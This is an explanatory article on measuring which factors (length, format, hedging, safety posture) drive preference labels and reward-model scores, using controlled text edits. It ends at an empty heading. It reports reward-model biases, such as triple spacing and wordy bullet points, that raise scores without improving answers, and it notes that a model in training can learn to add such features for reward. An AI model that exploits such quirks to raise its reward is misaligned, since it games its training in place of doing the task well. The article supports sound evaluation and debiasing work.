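# Controlled text edits for isolating factors in preference data: length, format, safety posture and hedging

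## Why ordinary preference comparisons do not show which factor mattered

Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, ask people called raters which of two answers is better, then train their models to give more answers like the ones the raters chose. This training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response the rater chose.

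A preference label records which response was chosen, but not why. The chosen response may be longer, more accurate, better laid out and more cautious than the other. To separate these properties with controlled text edits, an experimenter rewrites a response so that one property, called the factor, changes and the rest stay the same, then checks whether the judgement changes too. The factor may be length, format (lists, headings, bold text), hedging (wording that expresses uncertainty) or safety posture (how cautiously the response treats the request).

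### From comparisons to scores

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers usually use them to train a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to give any response a numerical score. In the standard design that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, a language model processes the prompt and the response, and one extra layer turns its internal state at the final token (a word or piece of a word) into a single score for the whole response. An LLM judge does a similar job without a score, as a general-purpose language model prompted to say which of two responses is better.

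The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects scores with choices. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 0.5 gives about 62%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

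The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves the fit to the data unchanged. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another, so averaging raw scores across prompts requires care. The formula is also an assumption about raters, and it can be wrong. Raters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that no set of scores can represent such a cycle.

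### Confounding

Suppose someone tests whether a reward model favours long responses in the obvious way, by comparing the average scores of long and short responses. The invented figures below describe a reward model that gives 2 points to every accurate response and 0 to every inaccurate one, regardless of length.

| | Accurate (score 2) | Inaccurate (score 0) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
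| 100 long responses | 80 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 100 short responses | 40 | 60 | 0.8 |

Long responses score 0.8 points higher than short ones, but the entire gap is due to accuracy, because the long responses happen to be accurate more often. Length is confounded with accuracy, so comparing responses by length attributes the effect of accuracy to length.

Win rates have the same problem. If raters chose according to these scores and the Bradley–Terry formula, and each comparison paired a random long response with a random short one, the long response would win about 65% of the time. Real datasets contain similar win rates. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a collection that developers have used to train several open reward models. When only one response used list-style formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. That percentage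 is consistent with raters liking lists, but also with better answers having lists more often.

Collecting more comparisons does not show which factor mattered. Frauen and colleagues consider an LLM judge that is systematically biased towards long responses, with no unbiased human labels to check it against. More judgments from that judge would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate of the wrong quantity.

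In the invented table, we can easily separate length from accuracy by comparing long with short responses among the accurate ones only, and then among the inaccurate ones. Both comparisons give a difference of zero. Regression adjustment extends this idea to many properties at once, but it requires measuring every property that correlates with length and affects the score. Some combinations of properties are also rare in natural text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and brevity. A complete answer usually needs elaboration, so few responses are both complete and succinct, and the comparison would depend mostly on those few.

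They also measured how much such entanglement harms reward models. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings from 0 to 5 for each response's truthfulness and instruction-following. To know the right answer in advance, they set the preference labels with a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. Then they trained reward models on samples in which the correlation between the two properties ranged from 0 to 0.9, and tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

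| Correlation in training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is the realistic one. A developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the same source would see 67.8% and miss the eight-point drop. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the two properties were never perfectly correlated, so unlimited data could in principle separate them. With the amounts of data that people actually have, the models learned a mixture of the two.

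Raters can also introduce confounding. In many datasets, the person who compares the responses also wrote the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask specialised questions, receive answers full of technical terms, and like such answers more than other people would. The data would then show a preference for jargon, but only among people whose questions tend to elicit it. Assigning prompts to raters at random removes this problem but does not separate properties that occur together in the responses.

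### The quantity that the comparison should measure

The question behind all this is a counterfactual one: what score would this same response have received if only its length had been different? Statisticians write such questions in terms of potential outcomes, the results that would follow under each of two conditions. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, apply the notation to reward models. Let x be a prompt, let Y(1) be a response that has the factor, and let Y(0) be the same response without it, identical in every other respect. Let R be the reward model's score. The average effect of the factor is

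E[R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0))],

where E stands for the average over prompts and responses. Sorting existing responses into two groups gives something else:

E[R(x, Y) | factor present] − E[R(x, Y) | factor absent].

In the invented table, the first expression equals 0 and the second equals 0.8. Reber and colleagues imagine a more realistic dataset, in which the most negative texts also tend to have typos and sloppy formatting. The difference between the average scores of positive and negative texts then includes the effect of the typos, so a reward model with no sensitivity to sentiment could appear to have a strong one.

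The first expression is hard to calculate from an ordinary dataset because the dataset contains only one of the two versions. For example, it might contain a 300-word response but not a 150-word version with the same content, because nobody wrote one.

### What a gap in average length can and cannot show

Much of the evidence people cite about length is descriptive. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, analysed HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic with about 169,000 pairs of conversations that raters compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. Chosen responses averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of just under three words. Oprea and Bâra read this as a consistent but modest bias towards length.

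The sample rows that Oprea and Bâra print contain whole dialogues, so their totals probably include the earlier turns of the conversation, which are the same for both responses. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports far smaller figures for the same dataset, 79.6 tokens for preferred answers and 75.7 for the others. This gap is about 5% of a reply, compared with less than 2% in Oprea and Bâra's figures. It is still small relative to the standard deviation within each group, which is about 74 tokens.

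Other collections favor longer responses more strongly. In the reward-model training data that *RRM* (2024) describes, the chosen response was the longer one in around 60% of pairs, and *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found chosen responses generally longer across 14 commonly used datasets. Neither finding shows that the responses were chosen for their length, and the second paper calls it an oversimplification to attribute human preference to length alone. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models that score long texts, has more short texts among its rejected responses. The paper does not call this a bias, because longer responses in that setting often contain more useful information, so length is tied to usefulness there as it is to accuracy in the invented table.

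A gap of 16 characters also doesn't show that length hardly matters. Suppose the accuracy figures in the table were swapped, so that 40 of the long responses and 80 of the short ones were accurate, and the reward model added 0.8 points to every long response. Both groups would then average 1.6, so comparing the averages would not reveal the effect of length.

Effects can also cancel across prompts. Oprea and Bâra found refusals in about 72 to 73% of both chosen and rejected responses, and concluded that refusal alone introduces no strong bias. But the two rates could also match if refusals were regularly chosen on harmful requests and regularly rejected on harmless ones. In the same study, giving a reward model the response length as an extra input raised its ability to tell chosen from rejected responses from 0.74 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Length therefore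 carried some information that the gap in averages barely shows. This doesn't prove that length caused the preferences either, because length could again be a proxy for completeness.

A small gap in the data can also have a large effect in training. Park and colleagues trained a model on HH-RLHF with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model from the pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model's answers were twice as long, on average, as those in the dataset.

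### The controlled edit

An experimenter can write the missing twin, which gives an edited pair, two versions of one response meant to differ only in the target factor. A reward model can score both versions, or a rater or an LLM judge can compare them directly. For the first invented table, this method correctly gives an average effect of zero, because lengthening an accurate short response without changing its content leaves its score at 2, and lengthening an inaccurate one leaves its score at 0. Both versions answer the same prompt, so any arbitrary amount the reward model adds for that prompt cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

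The idea came from work on text classifiers. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) worried that programs that label film reviews as positive or negative relied on incidental words, such as the names of genres. They paid crowd workers to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A neural network trained on the original reviews labelled 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the revised versions, where guessing would get 50%. After training on both sets, it reached 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the revised versions. Each genre word now appeared in a positive and a negative version of nearly the same text, so it no longer predicted the label.

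*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) later used a simple mathematical model to show that the benefit shrinks when several features are legitimately relevant to the label and editors change only a few of them. Crowd workers who rely on simple patterns to make minimal edits are likely to leave many of these features unchanged.

Kaushik and colleagues' workers knew which label they wanted and changed whatever words carried it. With preference data, the editor instead chooses a factor, such as length or hedging, without knowing what the judgement will be. The conclusion is valid only if the edit changed that factor and nothing else. Today the editor is usually a language model, and Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, nearly always corrected typos when asked to change something else. Such off-target changes reintroduce confounding,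 which Reber and colleagues try to cancel by rewriting each response twice.

Even imperfect edits test an explanation more rigorously than reading the two responses and guessing. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o propose behaviours that might explain why a reward model had scored one response above another. They added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response, removed it from the higher-scoring one, and scored both again. Across three reward models, both scores moved as predicted for only 35 to 38% of the proposals. Some of the failures were presumably due to bad explanations and others may have been due to bad edits, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

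## Choosing the factor and the comparison

To test whether a reward model favours longer responses, an experimenter has to decide how to lengthen them. A 150-word answer about computer storage could grow to 300 words by repeating its points, giving examples or adding facts. Compared with the original, a reward model might score the repetitive version lower, the version with examples the same and the version with more facts higher, so length may not have a single effect.

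### Versions of a factor

The same problem arises in medicine. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, a guide to causal inference, gives the example of "starting breastfeeding". Some mothers who start continue for at least three months, others stop sooner, and some also give their babies other food. These versions may affect a baby's weight differently, so a study needs to define the treatment more precisely.

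In a text edit, the instruction to the editor defines the factor being changed. Reber and colleagues point out that "more helpful" leaves the editor to decide what helpfulness is, while "more helpful, providing additional relevant information or clarification" specifies much of what is meant. Their own instruction for length was loose, because it told GPT-4o only to make each answer longer and change nothing else. When GPT-4o lengthened an answer that listed the advantages of solid-state drives in short fragments, it also explained the items and tidied the list. The reward model's score rose from 0.134 to 0.174, a rise that reflects explanation and neatness as well as length.

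A factor's name can also suggest the wrong edit. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested "vagueness" by asking for a broad overview of many aspects of a topic, without much detail. The reverse instruction asked for more depth on the most relevant aspect, at roughly the same length. Their results concern breadth without depth, and may not apply to answers full of words like "various" and "somewhat". *DynaCF* (2026) lists length and verbosity as separate factors, but its length edit shortens redundant text and its verbosity edit removes repetition and non-essential phrases. These edits are nearly the same, and neither shows the effect of removing facts.

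All four factors in preference data have versions that a reward model could treat differently:

| Factor | Different ways to add it |
|---|---|
| Length | Repeat points in other words; add examples; add relevant facts |
| Format | Turn paragraphs into bullet points; add headings; put key terms in bold |
| Hedging | Put "maybe" or "I think" before claims; add one general disclaimer; give a probability for the uncertain claim |
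| Safety posture | Add a warning to a full answer; leave out the riskiest step; refuse |

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that every text edit combines the factor with the particular words that express it. They describe three remedies from the causal inference literature. An experimenter can narrow the instruction until the remaining versions all have the same effect, try several versions and check that the results agree, or establish conditions under which an average over versions is meaningful. Yang and colleagues use the third and compare their edits with paraphrases as placebo rewrites.

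An average over versions depends on how often the editor uses each one. If GPT-4o usually lengthens answers by adding examples and another model usually does it by repeating points, the two editors could produce different "effects of length" for the same reward model. Testing several versions separately takes more work but would reveal that difference. An experimenter who can test only one version should name it in the results, for example by reporting the effect of adding examples rather than the effect of length.

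### Adding the factor and removing it

The experimenter also has to choose which responses to edit. One option is to take responses that already have the factor and remove it. In the notation for potential outcomes, this measures the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT):

ATT = E[R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0)) | factor present].

The other option is to take responses that lack the factor and add it, which measures the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU):

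ATU = E[R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0)) | factor absent].

Both formulas subtract the score without the factor from the score with it, so a positive number means the factor raises the reward model's score. The average effect over all responses is the average of the two results, weighted by the shares of responses that have and lack the factor.

The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for hedging when the question is open and subtracts 1 point when the answer is settled. Suppose also that the people or models who wrote the responses mostly hedged in the right places:

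| | Open questions | Settled questions | Effect of hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 responses with hedging | 40 | 10 | ATT = +0.6 |
| 50 responses without hedging | 10 | 40 | ATU = −0.6 |

Removing existing hedges lowers scores by 0.6 on average, and adding hedges to responses that had none also lowers them by 0.6. If a study edited all 100 responses and reported only the average score difference between hedged and unhedged versions, that difference would be zero.

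*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains that the ATT and ATU differ when the effect and the share of cases with the factor both vary between the same groups of cases. Here hedging helps on open questions and hurts on settled ones, and 80% of responses to open questions contain hedging, compared with 20% of responses to settled ones. If hedging were equally common on both kinds of question, the ATT and ATU would be equal.

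Reber and colleagues found that the two effects can differ substantially for real reward models, and see no general reason to expect them to match. Results from He and colleagues also suggest that the effects can differ. They repeated their two-way test with a language model they had trained to propose behaviours. In the most successful setup, adding the behaviour raised the lower score for 65% of the proposed behaviours, and removing it reduced the higher score for 59%. Both edits worked for only 48%, so about a quarter of the behaviours that passed the addition test failed the removal test. Poor edits may again explain some of those failures, and the two tests also started from different responses.

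The choice depends on what the experimenter wants to know. A developer who plans to strip disclaimers from existing training data needs the ATT. A developer who worries that a model in training will learn to add disclaimers to increase its reward needs the ATU, because the model would add them to answers that currently have none.

Some responses are unsuitable for editing in either direction. When Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". They therefore used only datasets in which the factor made sense throughout. For hedging, this would exclude responses that make no claims, such as poems and greetings. *DynaCF* shortens a chosen response only if it is substantially longer than the rejected one, which limits the edits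 to cases where length could plausibly have decided the comparison.

### Separating the factor from the rest of the text

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, give a more general definition of the effect of one property of a text. They divide a text into focal language, which carries the property under study, and non-focal language, which is everything else. If S stands for the non-focal language and R for the reader's reaction or the reward model's score, the isolated effect is

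E[R(1, S) − R(0, S)],

where 1 and 0 indicate whether the focal language is present. S has the same distribution in both terms, so the formula averages over many possible surroundings and gives both conditions the same ones. The natural effect, by contrast, lets S differ between texts with and without the focal language, as it does in ordinary writing. Funny film scripts, for example, also tend to be optimistic, so the natural effect of humour includes part of the effect of optimism.

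To estimate an isolated effect from existing texts, a researcher has to describe S in numbers and adjust for it, but any description leaves something out. Suppose 60% of hedged responses and 20% of the others contain an apology, and a reward model subtracts 1 point for an apology and nothing for a hedge. A researcher who does not record apologies will estimate the effect of hedging as −0.4, the 40-point difference in frequency multiplied by the effect of an apology. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias.

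Using Amazon reviews, Lin and colleagues simulated the number of "helpful" votes from ten categories of words, so they knew the true effect of each category. Then they estimated each effect while adjusting for between two and nine of the other categories. The more categories they adjusted for, the closer the estimates came to the truth.

That was a favourable test, because only the ten categories and random noise influenced the votes. With real text, a very detailed description can almost determine whether the focal language is present. This leaves few comparable texts, just as few answers are both complete and succinct. Lin and colleagues also studied Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial provided the true effect. The 95% confidence interval for every estimate included both the trial's result and zero.

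A controlled edit does not require describing S, because each response already has its own surroundings and the editor tries to leave them unchanged. The choice of starting responses determines which surroundings the average covers. But if the editor added an apology with every hedge, the estimate in the example above would be wrong by one point, and checking length and grammar would not reveal the problem.

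Isolating a factor is sometimes the wrong aim. *Text-Transport* (2023) studies natural effects instead, because optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion and the effect of optimism alone is hard to interpret. Similarly, chatbots usually refuse with an apology or an explanation, so the score of a bare "No" is poor evidence of how people rate the refusals they actually receive. It may be better to treat the refusal and its usual apology as one factor and to say so.

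### Edited pairs and conflict pairs

An edited pair shows how much a factor matters when the two responses are equal in substance. A conflict pair gives the attractive feature to the worse response, to test whether the factor can make a reward model or judge rank that response higher.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.8 points for bullet points, and only the worse response has them. If the better response is ahead by 2 points on substance, its lead shrinks to 1.2, and under the Bradley–Terry formula it wins 77% of the time instead of 88%. If it is ahead by only 0.5 points, it ends up 0.3 points behind and wins 43% of the time instead of 62%. The bonus for bullet points is the same in both cases, but the results differ because results on conflict pairs also depend on the gap in substance. To measure the factor's effect, the experimenter must also test the worse response without the feature. The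 benchmark RM-Bench allows this because it presents both correct and incorrect answers in several styles.

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduced PreferenceHack, a benchmark that has no such plain versions. Its three text-only splits each contain 920 test pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which each LLM judge, GPT-4o or the smaller open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, picked the better response.

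| Split | Better response | Worse response | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Short human summary of a Reddit post | Wordy, repetitive summary by GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Format | Reply that raters chose in HH-RLHF | Rejected reply, rewritten as an unhelpful list | 48.0% | 41.6% |
| Positivity | Answer from a dataset of instructions | The same answer, rewritten to flatter the reader and omit useful information | 92.4% | 88.7% |

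The way the benchmark's pairs were built does not support the conclusion that judges are helpless against length, weak against lists and nearly immune to flattery. The main text describes the worse responses as incorrect answers to which GPT-4o-mini added length, lists or a positive tone while keeping their errors. The prompts in the appendix, however, instruct GPT-4o-mini to write the long summaries from scratch and, for the other two splits, to make the answers unhelpful.

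In the length split, the two summaries have different authors and may cover different parts of the post. GPT-4o-mini was told not to add facts that weren't in the article, but its five sentences could still include points that the short human summary left out. GPT-4o may have chosen the longer summaries for their coverage or fluency. The high scores in the positivity split could mean that judges resist flattery or only that they notice empty answers. The format scores don't measure how often the judges would have preferred the rejected replies before GPT-4o-mini turned them into lists.

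High scores are also ambiguous. The paper's proposed method adapts Qwen with 80 example pairs from each split, and it raised the score on the length split to 78.4%. But a judge that always picked the shorter summary would do better on this split, because the better summary is shorter by design. The improvement could therefore reflect more attention to quality or a new preference for short answers. Testing the adapted judge on pairs in which the longer response is better would help distinguish these explanations.

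### When an effect is a bias

Even an accurately measured effect may not be a bias, because the factor may be part of what makes a response good. If someone asks how to clean a bathroom with bleach, a warning not to mix it with ammonia is useful information, and a reward model should score the answer lower without it. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow. Hedging can determine whether a claim is true. If a drug makes one patient in ten drowsy, "this drug may make you drowsy" is accurate, and removing "may" makes the sentence false for most readers. Removing the hedge then changes the substance of the answer, however careful the editor is.

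In the earlier table, the reward model rewarded hedges on open questions and penalised them on settled ones. That is probably what its developers would want, although the ATT of +0.6 looks like a bias towards hedging and the ATU of −0.6 looks like a bias against it. Another reward model might add 0.3 points for every hedge. Its effects would be smaller and consistent, but it would reward hedges on settled facts.

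To call an effect a bias, an experimenter therefore needs a separate standard for how large the effect should be. Yang and colleagues say their own method measures whether a model is sensitive to a factor, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. MedPerturb, one of the datasets they re-examined, shows a practical way to set the standard. It contains patient descriptions with the gender changed or removed, and it excludes gender-specific conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer. Gender should not affect the medical advice in the remaining cases, so a real effect of gender would be a fault. A test of hedging could similarly use only questions with settled answers, and a test of warnings could use only requests that carry no risk.

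## Writing the edits and checking what they changed

After choosing a factor and a set of responses, an experimenter needs a second version of each response. A fixed rule, a person or a language model can edit the original, or a language model can answer the prompt again under a different instruction.

### Four ways to make an edit

| Method | Example | What it holds fixed | What can still change |
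|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A script deletes the symbols for bold text, headings and lists | Every word | Readability, if list items run together |
| Human edit | An editor removes the hedges from an answer | Whatever the editor notices and leaves alone | Wording, according to each editor's habits |
| LLM rewrite | A language model receives the answer and an instruction to remove the hedges | Most of the text, if the model follows the instruction | Typos, grammar, tone, small facts |
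| Fresh generation | A language model answers the prompt again, this time with an instruction to sound certain | The prompt and the model | Facts, examples, order, errors and everything else |

A fixed rule gives the tightest control. A script that strips Markdown, the plain-text symbols that chatbots use for layout, such as the asterisks around a bold phrase, leaves every word in place and does the same thing every time. But rules only suit factors that a programmer can define by characters. A script that shortened an explanation, for example, might drop a step. Even stripping Markdown can do damage, because an asterisk in a line of code may mean multiplication.

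People can make edits that depend on meaning, as Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers did, but they work slowly and edit differently from one another. Language models are much cheaper. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 for GPT-4o to rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the results. But language models also make off-target changes, such as the typo corrections described earlier.

Fresh generation gives the weakest control because the second response doesn't start from the first. Suppose a developer asks a model how vaccines work, then asks again with an instruction to be brief. The brief answer may leave out immune memory, use another analogy and contain an error that the long answer lacks. Random differences such as the choice of analogy average out over many pairs, but if brief answers usually cover fewer points, length is again confounded with coverage. Reber and colleagues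 similarly criticize an earlier method that produced pairs by adding guidance such as "respond in a kind way" to the prompt, because it doesn't ensure that the two responses share their other properties.

### Writing the instruction for an LLM

The instruction should first state the target factor as a concrete change, such as "add 'probably' or 'may' to the main claim" rather than "sound less confident".

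The rewriting prompt should also list what must stay the same. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, told their rewriting models to preserve a response's approximate length, style and tone. For format edits, the list also included factual content and all other formatting. For edits that inserted false details, it also included whether the response refused the request. They also told the models not to correct mistakes or remove harmful content unless the edit required it.

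It also helps to tell the model where to edit. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) had a language model first pick out the words relevant to a property, such as clarity or assertiveness, and then edit the response around those words. When He and colleagues tested a similar method on 50 pairs of responses, two LLM graders scored each rewrite from 1 to 10 for making the intended change and little else.

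| Edit | Plain instruction | Instruction with the relevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a behaviour | 9.4 and 9.4 | 9.6 and 9.5 |
| Removing a behaviour | 8.0 and 8.4 | 9.3 and 9.2 |

With the plain instruction, removing a behaviour was harder than adding one, probably because a behaviour can run through a whole response, while adding one often takes only a sentence. Pointing to the passages may not explain all of the improvement, because He and colleagues' method also kept only behaviours that were clearly present in one response and weak or absent in the other. GPT-5-mini, one of the graders, also wrote the rewrites.

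The prompt given to the rewriting model shouldn't reveal which result the experimenter hopes for. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reproduces a template, based on one by Jiang and colleagues, that gives the rewriter both responses' reward scores, names the property that supposedly explains the difference, and asks for a better version of the lower-scoring response. This suits Jiang and colleagues' goal of finding small edits that reverse a reward model's choice. It is a poor way to measure one factor, because the prompt encourages the rewriter to improve the response in any way it can.

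An instruction for adding a hedge could read as follows:

> Add one expression of uncertainty ("probably", "may" or "I think") to the main factual claim in the response below. Keep everything else word for word, including the order, layout, tone, spelling mistakes and factual errors. Do not add an apology, a disclaimer or a reason for the uncertainty. For example, "The bridge opened in 1932. It has eight lanes." becomes "The bridge probably opened in 1932. It has eight lanes." If the response makes no factual claim, return "NO EDIT". Otherwise, return only the edited response.

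The example shows the model how small the edit should be and that the second sentence should stay unchanged. The ban on apologies keeps hedges from being confounded with apologies, the problem described earlier. Removing hedges needs a separate instruction and example.

The experimenter then tries the instruction on a few dozen responses, including awkward ones such as refusals, poems and five-word answers. Reber and colleagues describe a cycle of generating rewrites, reading them and clarifying the instruction. If the model hedges every sentence, for instance, the experimenter can change the instruction to ask for "one" hedge. It is best to revise the instruction without looking at the reward scores, because someone who keeps changing it until an effect appears may end up with a version that produces the effect by changing something other than the intended factor.

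Once the instruction is final, the experimenter records the exact version and settings of the rewriting model and edits responses that were not used to draft the instruction.

### Checking the edits

The first check is whether the target factor changed. A script can count bullet points, but hedging and tone usually require a reader or an LLM judge. Failed edits shrink the measured effect. If an edit succeeds on 77% of responses and leaves the rest untouched, a true effect of 1 point will appear as 0.77. The measured effect also shrinks if many of the original responses already had the factor the edit was meant to add.

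The second check compares the claims in both directions. Every claim in the edited version should follow from the original, which rules out additions, and every claim in the original should follow from the edited version, which rules out omissions. He and colleagues give several edits of "You can expect around 70% accuracy", an answer to a question about a model's performance after an update. One rewords the estimate and passes in both directions. Another adds that the speaker has roughly 80–90% confidence in the estimate. The original doesn't support that figure, so this edit fails in the first direction, and a higher score could be due to the extra information.

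Small additions are easy to miss. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a film review to start with a vowel, it changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". The reward model gave both versions −5.2, so the new claim had no visible effect on the score here.

The comparison needs adjusting when the target factor affects the claims themselves. "The bridge opened in 1932" supports "The bridge probably opened in 1932", but not the other way round. For a hedging edit, the checker can ignore the hedges and compare the rest. For an edit that lengthens a response with new facts, the checker only needs to test whether the edited response supports the original, because the original can't be expected to support facts that were added on purpose.

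The third check measures everything else that the experimenter can count or rate: words, list items, hedges, tone and the number of correct statements. The spread matters as well as the average. If an edit adds 40 words to half of the responses and removes 40 from the other half, the average length doesn't change, but almost every pair differs in length. Jiang and colleagues also use word-level edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other. A large distance can suggest that an edit changed more than intended, but a small distance doesn't rule this out, since deleting "not" counts as a single change.

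Rewrites need to be measured as well as read. Reber and colleagues found that reading them shows whether the target changed but is less effective at catching other changes. Such changes can look harmless, as in an example from He and colleagues. A user had asked why waves are always on land, and the edit was supposed to make a poor answer invite the user to specify the type of wave. The rewriter added the invitation but also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, and the score rose by about 2.5 points. When the rewriter removed a similar invitation from a better answer and changed nothing else, the score fell by only 0.3. The two answers differ in other ways, but deleting the moon question could easily account for part of the 2.5-point rise.

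The last check is to repeat the edits with a different rewriting model. If one model always adds a friendly closing line and the other never does, the measured effects will differ, which signals a problem. The check will miss unintended changes that both models make. Many models tidy text as they rewrite it, so the experimenter may still have to cancel the effect of rewriting statistically, by rewriting each response twice.

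### A search for biases with three rewriting models

Wang and colleagues applied most of these checks while searching for unknown biases, meaning properties that a reward model rewards but a good judge disfavors. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models. Their judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, stood in for human opinion.

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as requests for medical advice and questions about political figures, and had language models generate prompts for each. Six open models answered the prompts, and Skywork scored the answers. Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt along with their scores and proposed properties that might explain the differences in score. They reversed the scores before showing them to this model, so that the answers Skywork scored highest appeared to be the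 worst. This encouraged the model to look for faults in those answers.

The proposals then went through repeated rounds of selection, as in an evolutionary algorithm. In each round, GPT-5-mini added each property to a sample of answers, and Wang and colleagues compared every edited answer with its original. They kept the properties that raised Skywork's score most and appealed to the judge least, and had a language model propose four variations on each. With the same total number of proposals, five rounds seemed to work better than a single large batch, although Wang and colleagues ran each method only once.

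The final tests used GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast as rewriters. Seventeen properties from seven topics reached this stage. To count as a bias, a property had to raise Skywork's score and reduce the judge's preference for the response in edits by at least two of the three rewriters. Ten properties met this criterion.

They also tested the quality of the edited pairs in four ways:

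- **Presence.** GPT-5-mini looked for the property in each rewrite. For 16 of the 17 properties it found it in at least 91% of rewrites. For the other, long bullet points in lists of ideas for TikTok videos, it found it in 77%.
- **Minimality.** GPT-5-mini scored pairs from 1 to 10, where 10 meant that the two versions differed only in the property. Between 95% and 99% of each rewriter's pairs scored 9 or 10.
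- **Guessing.** A language model saw pairs without being told the property and guessed what it was. Another model rated 93% of the guesses as having essentially or exactly the right meaning.
- **Agreement.** Across 4,320 responses, the score changes from any two rewriters had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

These results are good but not conclusive. GPT-5-mini graded its own rewrites along with the others, though it gave Grok's just as many perfect scores. The guessing test shows that the property was the most noticeable difference between the versions, but a smaller difference could still have affected the score. A correlation of about 0.5 still allows much disagreement on individual responses. The correlation also pools all 17 properties, so some of it may only reflect that certain properties have larger effects than others.

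One printed example shows a change that the minimality scores don't capture. A user asks how to sneak into a concert, and the original answer is a five-word refusal. The rewriter expanded it to 29 words to add a description of common mistakes that get people caught, which couldn't have been done without making the answer longer. The new version still refuses, but it also gives the user some information.

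To save money, Wang and colleagues used the original answers as the versions without the property, but some of the originals already had it. A third of those about conspiracy theories praised vigilance as responsible scepticism, one of the properties under test, so the measured effect of that property is probably too small.

Comparing the rewriters shows which results depend on the choice of rewriter. The table gives the average change in Skywork's score for four of the 17 properties.

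| Added property | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three spaces between words | +1.27 | +1.20 | +1.00 |
| Terms from cognitive psychology | +2.22 | +0.42 | +0.24 |
| Advice to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory | +1.73 | +2.08 | −0.17 |
| Long bullet points instead of short lines | +6.37 | +0.27 | +0.99 |

With GPT-5-mini's edits alone, long bullet points would have looked like by far the largest of the 17 biases. Results from the other two rewriters suggest that most of the 6.37 points came from something particular to GPT-5-mini's edits, perhaps extra content. GPT-5-mini produced the largest effect for 12 of the 17 properties, compared with about six expected by chance. It was the only rewriter used during the search, so the selection probably favoured properties that looked good because of how it edits. Switching rewriters between rounds could reduce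 this problem.

The spacing result is the most convincing and the strangest. A typo in one answer led to the proposal that Skywork rewards spelling mistakes, but adding them lowered the score by 0.40. Two variations on that idea were doubled words, which lowered the score by 0.76, and extra spaces between words, which raised it by 0.91. The next variation used exactly three spaces. On new prompts about politics, it raised the score by at least 1 point with each of the three rewriters, and the distributions of score changes were nearly identical across rewriters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the spaced-out version only 2% of the time.

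The rewriters agree closely, so hidden changes to the content are unlikely to explain the effect of triple spacing. A script that replaces every space with three would settle the question, because it can't change any words. The effect also depends heavily on the topic. Triple spacing clearly raised the score on 11 of the 20 topics and clearly lowered it on seven. It added 2.37 points to replies about conspiracy theories and took 3.68 points off workplace emails.

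### Looking inside the reward model

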